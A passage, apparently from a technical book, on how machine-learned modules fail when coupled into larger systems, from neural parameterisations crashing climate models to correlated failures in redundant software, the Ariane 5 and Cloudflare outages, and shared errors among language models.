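Each eigenvalue of T corresponds to a pattern that keeps its shape as it grows or shrinks. The eigenvalue's real part is the pattern's growth rate, and its imaginary part gives the pattern's speed. The two growth rates in the earlier two-module example were also eigenvalues. The climate calculation has many more variables, and researchers repeat it for a range of wavelengths.

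For the network that crashed after six days, the test found a growing pattern with a wavelength of about 6,300 kilometres and a speed of 44 metres per second. At its growth rate of 1.29 per day, the pattern would double in size every 13 hours and be about 2,300 times as large after six days.

A positive growth rate was not enough to predict a crash. Even after the researchers had stabilised this network, the test showed patterns that grew without moving. One of them, with a wavelength of about 630 kilometres, took three days to grow by a factor of 2.7. It resembled the clustering of tropical storms in detailed simulations, and it did not crash the model. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore treated a growing pattern as dangerous only if it travelled faster than 5 metres per second, a threshold based on very few networks.

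### A cause that was really an effect

The network from the tropical simulation had learned that moist air high in the atmosphere goes with heavy rain. The two occur together in the training data because storms carry moisture upwards. Storms start because of conditions in the lower atmosphere, so the moisture high up is mostly a result of the storm, but the network used it as a cause. This mistake can improve the score in an isolated test, because the recorded moisture and rain always occur together. In a coupled run, an error that moistens the upper air can make the network predict a storm that should not exist, and the storm's heating and moistening then feed back into the model.

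Earlier work had stabilised this network by retraining it without temperature and humidity from the upper atmosphere. To find out which of these inputs mattered, Brenowitz and colleagues set the corresponding entries in the sensitivity matrix to zero and repeated the eigenvalue test. The speeds in the table are for patterns that grew faster than 0.05 per day.

| Upper-level humidity | Upper-level temperature | Fastest growing pattern | Coupled run |
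|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Included | Removed | 50 m/s | Not tested |
| Removed | Included | 100 m/s | Not tested |
| Removed | Removed | 1 m/s | Stable |

Removing humidity alone produced a wave that grew even faster, although humidity was the input with the obvious causal problem. Only removing both inputs eliminated the fast waves. An engineer who corrected only the fault that seemed most important could have made no progress. The two middle rows are predictions, since nobody ran those versions in the climate model.

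The same repair, removing the upper-level inputs, failed on the unstable network from the other climate model. That network still crashed after about three days, and its crashes began outside the tropics and developed more gradually. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that it fitted its difficult training data less well.

Running this network on 128 randomly altered copies of each input and averaging the outputs made it more stable, because averaging smooths out abrupt responses to small changes. According to the eigenvalue test, the dangerous waves would largely disappear once the random changes reached about 16% of the input values. In the climate model, no run lasted more than 21 days with changes of 15% or less, while runs with 20% lasted much longer. The test's threshold was therefore roughly right, even though its equations ignore the Earth's rotation, which matters outside the tropics.

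The test is not yet a reliable check to run before coupling. For the unstable network, the researchers applied it to atmospheric conditions found by tracing a crash backwards, so they needed a coupled run first. The raw sensitivities were also so noisy that even the stable network appeared to have growing waves that travelled faster than 300 metres per second. The test could tell the two networks apart only after the researchers averaged the sensitivities over randomly altered inputs. They advise against using this averaging as a general fix, because large random changes push the inputs outside the training data.

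### Why random forests held up better

Rasp's review includes a random forest that O'Gorman and Dwyer fitted to a traditional parameterisation. The forest ran stably inside a climate model and reproduced that model's climate. A forest's output is bounded, so its predicted heating can't grow without limit, as the last step of the hypothesis requires.

A random forest also preserves some of the physics, because its predictions are averages of training examples. If every example conserves energy, their average will too, at least approximately. A neural network fitted to the same examples is not guaranteed to conserve energy.

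A loop can be unstable even if the forest's output is bounded, as in the earlier example of a forest used as a controller. A forest can also amplify small waves within the range of its training data, although its output stays bounded. O'Gorman and Dwyer's forest had an easier task than the networks, because a traditional parameterisation gives cleaner training data than a fine simulation that researchers have to average. A later forest learned from a cloud-resolving simulation, so forests aren't limited to imitating traditional schemes.

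Researchers have still worked mostly on neural networks, partly because they expect these to fit the data better. Hundreds of teams later competed on an isolated version of the problem, and most of the winning entries were neural networks.

### Learning from the states a network creates

A network inside a climate model produces its own climate, which differs somewhat from the one in its training data. Rasp proposed training the network on the conditions it creates, much as engineers do with modules that imitate an expert.

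In his method, which he calls coupled online learning, the fine simulation serves as the expert. It runs alongside the climate model, and a constant correction keeps it close to the climate model's state. Suppose the fine simulation would warm a box by 0.5 °C during the next step, and the climate model's solver already accounts for 0.2 °C. The network's training target is then the remaining 0.3 °C. If the network begins to predict absurd heating, the error is immediately large, and training corrects it.

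If the correction is too weak, the two simulations drift apart, and the fine one no longer describes the conditions the network has created. A correction that is too strong can make the fine simulation behave unrealistically or crash.

Rasp demonstrated the method only on Lorenz 96, a simplified system with 36 slow variables, each linked to 10 fast ones. He deliberately started from models fitted to data with the wrong settings, and coupled learning brought them very close to the correct relation. He calls Lorenz 96 "probably too simple", and the test doesn't show whether the method would prevent crashes in a full climate model. In such a model, the fine simulation would have to run throughout the second stage of training, which takes a lot of computing power.

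### Ninety networks in coupled tests

By 2024, researchers had used ClimSim, a much larger set of training data, for a public competition on the website Kaggle. About 700 teams submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions for a share of $50,000. The organisers scored predictions only in isolation, and hundreds of teams beat the strongest existing network.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then tested whether the winners' ideas worked inside a climate model. They took one architecture from each of the top five teams and added the earlier network, a U-Net. They trained each of the six architectures in five configurations with three random seeds, for 90 networks in total. The networks also had to predict changes in cloud water and ice, which the first hybrid models had left out.

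Most of the networks ran stably for the four or five simulated years of the test. The grid was very coarse, with 384 columns for the whole world, and all the networks had a built-in rule that divides cloud into water and ice by temperature. Even so, this is a large improvement on the networks that crashed within two weeks.

Scores from isolated tests still did not predict which networks would fail when coupled. One configuration gave the networks extra inputs, including the heating and moistening from the previous two time steps. These inputs improved every architecture's scores in isolated tests, but their effects in coupled runs varied widely.

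| Architecture | Coupled runs, standard inputs | Coupled runs, extra inputs |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Stable | Stable |
| ConvNeXt (fourth place) | Severe drift | Stable, with the lowest temperature errors |
| Squeezeformer (first place) | Stable | Crashed within ten days |
| Pao Model (third place) | Stable | One run in three finished |
| Two recurrent networks (second and fifth place) | Stable | Temperature errors varied more between seeds |

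The Squeezeformer scored best of the six architectures in isolation, but the extra inputs made it the worst when run inside a climate model. Lin and colleagues suggest that its attention layers, which can relate any height to any other, may learn physically meaningless links between distant parts of a column, but they leave this question for later work.

The random seed also affected stability. Networks that differed only in their seed scored almost identically in isolation, as one would expect from underspecification. But in one configuration, one of the three Pao networks crashed in the fourth simulated year. In another, one of the three networks with the second-place architecture crashed in the fifth. A coupled test of only one network, or of only a year or two, would easily have missed these failures.

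The best coupled runs had errors 8% to 20% lower than the previous best model's, depending on the variable, but no single run was better on every variable. Only one of the 90 networks beat the previous model on moisture, and it was a U-Net, the same architecture as that model.

### Twenty years with noisy training inputs

Researchers often want to use a network in a climate model other than the one that produced its training data. This is harder because the new model's solver and remaining parameterisations produce a different atmosphere. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) moved a network from ClimSim to the climate model ICON.

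Their network also estimates its own error. Where it expects a large error, the model mixes in heating and moistening from ICON's traditional parameterisation. Heuer and colleagues first rank each estimated error against those on a set of held-out examples. If q is the percentage of held-out examples with a smaller estimated error, the network's share of the output is

λ = 1 for q below p₀, λ = 0 for q above p₁, and λ = (p₁ − q)/(p₁ − p₀) in between.

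With p₀ = 10 and p₁ = 60, the network has full control in the 10% of cases where its estimated error is smallest and none in the 40% where it is largest. At q = 35, the two parameterisations contribute equally.

This mixing improved several results in one-year runs, but it did not solve the stability problem. The original versions all became unstable after one and a half to three years, too late for a one-year test to detect.

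Heuer and colleagues then continued the training with random noise added to the network's inputs. After each pass through the training data, they increased the noise by 10%, or reduced it if the network's isolated R² score had dropped by more than 0.2. (An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and the networks had started at about 0.89.) The added noise allowed both the mixed version and the network on its own to run stably for 20 years.

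Training a module on noisy inputs can help because it penalises high sensitivity, and this tends to reduce the loop gain. If a module outputs wx, input noise with variance σ² raises its average squared error by w²σ². When two inputs are always equal in the record, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) fit it equally well, but independent noise on each input adds 0.5σ² to the error with the first pair and 13σ² with the second, so training favours the safer first pair.

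The noise also reduces the module's response to real changes, so the module loses some accuracy in isolated tests. If the true relation is y = x, the inputs have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the best weight falls from 1 to 0.8. Heuer and colleagues accepted a drop in R² of up to about 0.2 to get a network that could run for 20 years. Someone choosing between the two versions by their isolated test scores would probably have picked the one that later crashed.

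If the network's estimates of its own error had followed the same distribution in ICON as on the held-out examples, its average share with p₀ = 10 and p₁ = 60 would have been 35%. In the one-year run it was 67%, so the network was estimating smaller errors in an unfamiliar climate model. Heuer and colleagues regard the difference as a sign of a considerable shift in conditions, and they suggest that the network may be underestimating its errors. This weakens the argument that such a system would automatically return to traditional physics in a new climate, because the network that is extrapolating also produces the error estimate meant to trigger that return.

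### A decade of simulated cloud physics

Climate models also need a module for cloud microphysics, the formation and growth of droplets, ice crystals, rain and snow. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, trained a network for this task and ran it inside ICON for ten simulated years. Their training data covered the whole globe but only 12 days in January. They argue that this is enough because microphysics depends on local temperature, pressure and moisture, and not directly on the season or place. The simulation stayed stable for all ten years, which supports their argument, at least for the present climate.

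An earlier version of the network had done well in isolated tests, with an R² above 0.74, but needed substantial changes before it could run stably in ICON. Sarauer and colleagues added physical constraints that prevent negative amounts of water and excessively large changes in one time step. They also cleaned the training data, for example by removing cases in which the amount of rain, snow or another form of water grew more than tenfold in one time step, and by ruling out the formation of liquid water below −40 °C.

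The choice of training examples also affected stability. Most recorded changes are close to zero, so the researchers added more examples of extreme ones. When they added too many, the network predicted extremes too often and destabilised the coupled model. They found the right balance by testing repeatedly in ICON. The constraints, the data and the tuning all changed together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to stability.

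### Errors that remain in stable runs

Lin and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of errors in all six architectures. The upper atmosphere was too warm over the poles, and there was too little water vapour, especially in the tropics. The heaviest rain was also too weak, although the extra inputs partly corrected this.

Some of these errors probably begin in the networks' individual predictions. When tested on their own, all the networks made tropical air too moist near the surface and too dry higher up, and the error was larger where storms were stronger. Such errors can accumulate over thousands of time steps in coupled runs. Because the pattern was the same across architectures and seeds, Lin and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated network of the same general type would remove it. They suggest penalising average errors directly during training and giving the networks more information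 about the clouds within each column.

Heuer and colleagues compared their 20-year runs with observations and with ICON's traditional parameterisation. The average temperature near the surface was 0.5 °C too high with the traditional parameterisation, 1.03 °C too high with the network alone and 0.26 °C too low with one of the mixed versions. The typical error in average rainfall at each latitude was 0.38 millimetres a day with the traditional parameterisation, 0.46 with the network alone and 0.375 with the best mixed version. The mixed versions were slightly better on some measures and the traditional parameterisation was better on others, but it had an advantage because modellers had tuned ICON to work with it.

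The network on its own also failed to conserve energy. In a one-year run, it created or destroyed an average of about 26 watts per square metre in each column, compared with 1 watt for a mixed version whose network was trained with a penalty for such errors. Sarauer and colleagues report that the climate was about as realistic as with the traditional microphysics, but that the model's long-term average errors were not systematically smaller.

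### Oceans 4 °C warmer

The coupled tests so far used climates close to those in the training data, and ClimSim contains only one climate. But climate models are most useful for conditions nobody has observed. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) examined how NeuralGCM behaves when the sea is much warmer.

NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver with a neural network. Its developers trained the two together over many time steps so that errors would not build up. They used a reconstruction of the weather from 2001 to 2018 and satellite measurements of rain as training data. In familiar conditions, NeuralGCM simulates storms outside the tropics and the effects of El Niño about as well as physics-based models do, though it makes the storms too large.

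Chen and colleagues raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 °C or 4 °C and ran the model for 36 simulated years, three times for each amount of warming. In most regions, the sea temperature rarely varies by more than 2 °C from year to year, so they consider the larger increase out-of-distribution. For comparison, they used seven physics-based models run with seas 4 °C warmer.

| Response per °C of sea warming | Physics-based models, +4 °C | NeuralGCM, +2 °C | NeuralGCM, +4 °C |
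|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of air near the surface | 1.05 °C | 0.97 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Increase in precipitation | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

NeuralGCM stayed stable and produced reasonable global averages. But with seas 4 °C warmer, its air warmed by only about 3.0 °C, compared with 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker warming to NeuralGCM's lack of feedbacks from land. This may explain why it warms less in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why the air warmed so much less per degree of sea warming at 4 °C than at 2 °C. In one-year runs at 4 °C, the air warmed by 0.89 °C per degree of sea warming, so part of the shortfall developed over time.

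The differences were larger at higher altitudes. Near the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, NeuralGCM cooled the tropical air too much. Chen and colleagues consider this probably unphysical and trace it to the training record. Over recent decades, the surface has warmed while the lower stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. NeuralGCM had neither gas as an input, so it could only learn that a warm surface goes with a cold stratosphere. It then applied this relation in an experiment that warmed the sea but left both gases unchanged. A similar error in the network that predicted storms from upper-air moisture had caused a crash, whereas NeuralGCM's error produced a false climate.

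These temperature errors also affect the winds. For each degree of warming, the southern jet stream moves 0.38° of latitude towards the pole in the physics-based models but 0.64° towards the equator in NeuralGCM. The northern jet also moves towards the pole in the physics-based models, but it shows no statistically significant shift in NeuralGCM.

Nobody has observed a world with seas 4 °C warmer, so the physics-based models can only estimate the right answer. They agree closely on the direction of these jet shifts, and well-understood physics supports the pattern of warming behind them. NeuralGCM is therefore more likely to be wrong, but an engineer who monitored it only for instability would have seen nothing unusual in 36 years.

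## Why modules that share a data source fail together

Six different network architectures made nearly the same errors in the climate tests, so combining them would have corrected very little. This undermines engineers' common practice of protecting a system against a faulty module by adding others that do the same job. The system can compare the outputs of two modules or, with three, use the output that at least two agree on.

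Such redundancy works well only if the modules fail on different inputs. If each of two modules fails on 0.5% of inputs and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of inputs, or one in 40,000.

It is often reasonable to assume that hardware components wear out independently, since wear in one pump does not damage the pump beside it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, accepts this assumption for physical wear but cautions that it does not automatically hold for mistakes in a program's design. A design mistake is present from the start and takes effect whenever a particular kind of input arrives, so the same input can trigger mistakes in several modules at once.

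When a single shared cause makes several modules fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If two modules read the same sensor, a faulty reading gives both of them bad data, however well they are built. Suppose the sensor gives a bad reading on 0.1% of inputs and neither module can handle bad readings. Both modules then fail together on at least 0.1% of inputs, which is 40 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, and replacing either module with a more accurate one does not help.

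Modules can also fail together when the shared reading is correct. Two load models may be fitted to the same ten years of records, which include no cold holiday weekend like the one in December 2022. Both models can then be wrong in the same hour of such a weekend, even if they share no code and never exchange data.

### Separate teams, joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, calculated how often separately built modules fail together when some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the versions teams might build that fail on x. Now pick two versions at random, without letting one choice affect the other. Each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system receives in use gives

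P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p = E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version. The last step follows from the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

A variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly as often as predicted only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. The derivation assumes that the teams never influence each other, so the dependence comes entirely from the inputs. When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

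Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. A randomly chosen version fails on a hard input with probability θ = 0.5, and no version fails on the other inputs. Conditions then change so that 20% of inputs are hard.

| | 1% of inputs hard | 20% of inputs hard |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of one version, p | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Joint failure rate if independent, p² | 0.000025 | 0.01 |
| Var(θ) | 0.002475 | 0.04 |
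| Actual joint failure rate | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Before the change, the two versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. If one has failed, the input must be hard, so the other fails with probability 0.5 instead of 0.005. After the change, the joint failure rate is 2,000 times the figure an engineer would have calculated from the original test scores by assuming independence. Only the mix of inputs has changed, while the versions and θ for every input are the same. If the new conditions also include inputs that never occurred in testing, the engineer has no estimate of θ for them.

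Voting doesn't solve the problem in this example. When θ = 0.5, at least two of three versions fail with probability 0.5, so a majority vote fails as often as a single version. At θ = 0.1, voting lowers the failure probability to 0.028, but at θ = 0.6 it raises it to 0.648. In general, voting makes failure less likely on inputs that fewer than half of the possible versions get wrong, and more likely on inputs that more than half get wrong. Adding more versions strengthens both effects.

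Eckhardt and Lee also worked out a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and the average failure rate is 0.0002. Five versions with a majority vote then fail about 100 times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, when five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee chose these values of θ as a plausible illustration, because there was little evidence about the real ones.

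The formula gives an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair can do better. Engineers can also try to make the hard inputs differ between versions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If methods A and B have their own functions θ_A and θ_B, the same algebra gives

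P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions built by different methods can in theory fail together less often than independent ones. If method A has trouble with 1% of inputs and method B with a separate 1%, each version still fails on 0.5% of inputs, but the two never fail together. For fitted modules, using different algorithms may not be enough to prevent shared failures. If the shared record has no cold holiday weekends, every algorithm has to extrapolate to them.

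### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the mistakes that several versions shared.

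Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong.

The 27 versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. The actual number was 1,255, an excess of about 100 standard deviations, which is far too large to be due to chance. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

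Some of the students had made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to look at the angle at one of the points, which will be 0° or 180°, but these students forgot about 180°. As a result, one version failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. But sharing a mistake did not always make versions fail together. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

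Teaching at one university is unlikely to explain the joint failures, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone. Testing may also remove individual slips more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share.

The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of building multiple versions, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process, a small problem and too little testing. A UCLA study with a stricter process had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance.

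Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, whereas independence is a property of failures. Faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, as had happened in their own experiment. They also pointed to the NASA-led study, which used 20 versions and a process closely related to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. One of their critics had helped run it. Their case against independence is strong, but whether a better process would reduce joint failures was still open, because nobody had compared different processes in a controlled experiment.

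The reply also contains good evidence that redundancy helps. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three with a majority vote, about 17 times lower. In the NASA-led study, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. If the versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001, so voting helped much less than it would have with independent failures.

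This shortfall matters most where the required failure rate is extremely low. Aviation regulators allow critical airliner systems no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a very long test would probably not reveal joint failures occurring at several times the permitted rate.

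In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. The Shape of Code reports that agents from five vendors wrote 69 versions from the original specification, and 21 of them failed the acceptance test.

| Versions | Inputs with two or more failures, if independent | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
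| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The actual numbers for the three languages are so close that the same inputs may have caused most of the joint failures in each. The agents' training data probably overlap a great deal, but that may not be the cause, because the students' versions also failed together and the students had no common training set. Both groups worked from the same specification. People have often suggested that a shared specification causes common mistakes, but the post's author knows of no published study that tests this.

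### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software measured the rocket's motion and orientation. If the active one failed, the main computer was supposed to switch to the other. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why this backup was useless.

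The software was nearly the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This made it possible to restart the countdown quickly on Ariane 4 if it stopped at the last moment, but the function had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5.

The software calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The value could not reach this limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after engine ignition began, the conversion failed in the backup unit, then in the active unit about 0.05 seconds later.

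Each unit's processor shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The active unit also sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. MISO's state estimator stopped visibly in 2003, but here the main computer acted on the meaningless numbers and turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered so far that aerodynamic forces pulled it apart.

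Shutting down after an error is sensible if the cause is a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had concentrated on faults of this kind. A backup running the same software gives no protection against a design error, because it fails on the same inputs as the first copy. If a design error makes one copy fail with probability p, both fail together with probability p, instead of the p² expected if their failures were independent. Adding more copies does not reduce this probability.

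Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

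Tests of the inertial units alone missed the fault because they did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, which was missing from the specification. The coupled tests simulated complete flights but used software in place of the units, partly because engineers considered the real ones already fully qualified. The Board concluded that feeding the units simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault.

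Both units relied on a limit that was safe for every Ariane 4 flight, and the new trajectory took both past it at almost the same moment. Like failures of fitted modules, the accident happened in an untested range, although nobody had fitted the conversion to data and no faulty sensor reading caused it to fail.

### One file for Cloudflare's whole network

Cloudflare carries and filters internet traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, much of this traffic failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the outage the same day.

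Requests to Cloudflare customers' websites pass through software called the core proxy. One of its modules uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). The model depends on a file that lists its features, the characteristics it uses to score each request. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network, because the operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

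At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to change the access permissions on the database behind this file. The query that produced the list of features did not state which part of the database to search. Under the new permissions, it also found a second set of tables and returned duplicate entries. The proxy had a fixed limit of 200 features, to reserve memory in advance, and the model was using only about 60. The new file went over the limit. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but does not explain how that took it from about 60 features to more than 200.)

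Customers were moving from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time, so two different programs received the same bad file. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. Neither using two different programs nor running many machines prevented the failure, because they all used the same file.

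The failure also spread to services that relied on the proxy, including a data store and a login system. Engineers reduced the effect on these services shortly after 13:00 by bypassing the current proxy. At 14:30 they restored most traffic by distributing an earlier version of the file.

The cause was hard to find because the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. The permissions change had reached only some of the database machines, so whether each new file was good or bad depended on where the query ran. Cloudflare's status page, which another provider hosted, also went down during the same period. The two failures were unrelated, but some engineers suspected that an attack had caused both.

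The Cloudflare outage happened because, as on Ariane 5, a limit that had always been high enough was exceeded, and every copy of the software was exposed to the problem through a shared data path. The machine-learning model's predictions were not the cause. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as carefully as it checks data from users.

### Models with common training data

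Fitted modules can fail together even if they use separate files and sensors, because they may have learned from the same record. For regression models, the correlation between errors is usually a more informative measure than the joint failure rate, since nearly every output is wrong by some amount. Suppose N models have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ. The average of their outputs then has error variance

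σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Averaging ten models reduces the error variance by 90% if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 45% if ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, no number of models can reduce the variance by more than half. Averaging does not reduce a bias that every model has learned from the shared data.

When two models err in the same direction, comparing their predictions can still reveal a problem if the errors differ in size. At x = 3, the straight line and the random forest fitted earlier to y = x² are both far too low, but the line predicts 2.83 and the forest about 1, which is enough of a difference to show that something is wrong. Two forests would make about the same prediction, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

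Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of language models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used two public collections of answers.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement expected from random choice | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
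| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

This agreement makes it less useful to check one model against another. If two models are wrong on the same 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, a comparison will miss the error on 3% of all questions. If their wrong answers were picked at random from three options, it would miss only 1.7%.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even unrelated models might choose them. On questions with three wrong options, two unrelated models would have an agreement rate of 60% if each picked the same tempting option about three-quarters of the time. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for difficult inputs rather than difficult questions.

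Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models agreed most. In the Hugging Face collection, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same basic architecture agreed 7.6 points more often, with other measured factors held constant. In Helm, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 points more often, and accuracy mattered more. According to the fitted relation, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

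The link with accuracy is worrying because engineers who choose the best available models may also be choosing those with the most similar errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and others that also found more similar mistakes in more capable models. But part of the link could come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake.

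These comparisons can't show how much of the agreement comes from common training data, because the analysis covered company, architecture, size and accuracy but not overlap in the data. Sharing a company had a modest effect, which could mean either that training data matter little or that all the companies train on much the same public text. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

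Correlated errors also affect systems in which one model grades another. A grading model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In the Helm data, each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, and the overestimate tended to be larger for models from its own company. A grader from another company was therefore often a better check, but it still shared many of the graded model's errors.

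Another experiment simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. Firms with similar screening models may reject the same people, just as banks with similar risk models may react alike to the same market data. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since good screeners should agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

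Diversifying the information that models use can help more than changing the company or architecture behind them. The AI weather models, for example, tended to miss the same records. The physics-based HRES had smaller errors in record-breaking cases, though perhaps partly because it is a different kind of forecast, so combining the two approaches could correct errors that several AI models share. The two approaches would still have some risks in common, because both start from largely the same observations of current weather.

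## Modules retrained on data that other modules have shaped

Many fitted modules change the quantities they predict, unlike AI weather models, whose forecasts do not change the weather record they share. For example, a shop that forecasts high demand for a product may give it more shelf space and so sell more of it, and the next version of the forecasting module learns from those sales. Each cycle of this feedback loop lasts as long as the interval between retrainings, which can be anything from a day to a year.

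A disturbance that grows by 20% at each retraining doubles after about four retrainings. If engineers retrain monthly, the growth will look more like a gradual trend in the market than a malfunction. Engineers usually respond to drift in the record by retraining more often, but with weekly retraining this disturbance would double in about four weeks instead of four months.

### Direct and hidden loops

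Sculley and colleagues call it a direct feedback loop when a model influences the selection of its own future training data. For example, a bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If its first model wrongly rejects some group, later models get no examples that could correct the mistake.

In theory, the right remedy is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries options that look inferior in order to learn about them. Sculley and colleagues point out that these algorithms don't necessarily scale to the number of possible actions in real problems. A simpler measure is to randomise some of the model's choices or keep part of the data free from its influence.

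A hidden feedback loop connects two systems that influence each other only through the outside world. Suppose one module chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. If an engineer improves the product module, visitors will click on different reviews, which changes the data used to retrain the review module. Neither module reads the other's output, so a diagram of the system's data flows would not show the loop.

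The two systems can even belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues describe two investment firms with separate models of the stock market. A bug in one model changes what that firm buys, which moves prices and can change what the other firm's model recommends. Such loops are harder to detect if engineers rarely update the models, because the loops then act gradually.

### When retraining settles down

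In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank's model estimates that a borrower is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data once that model is in use. Retraining then chooses the parameters that would have worked best on the data the last model produced:

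θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The size of the shift is the smallest average distance that the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

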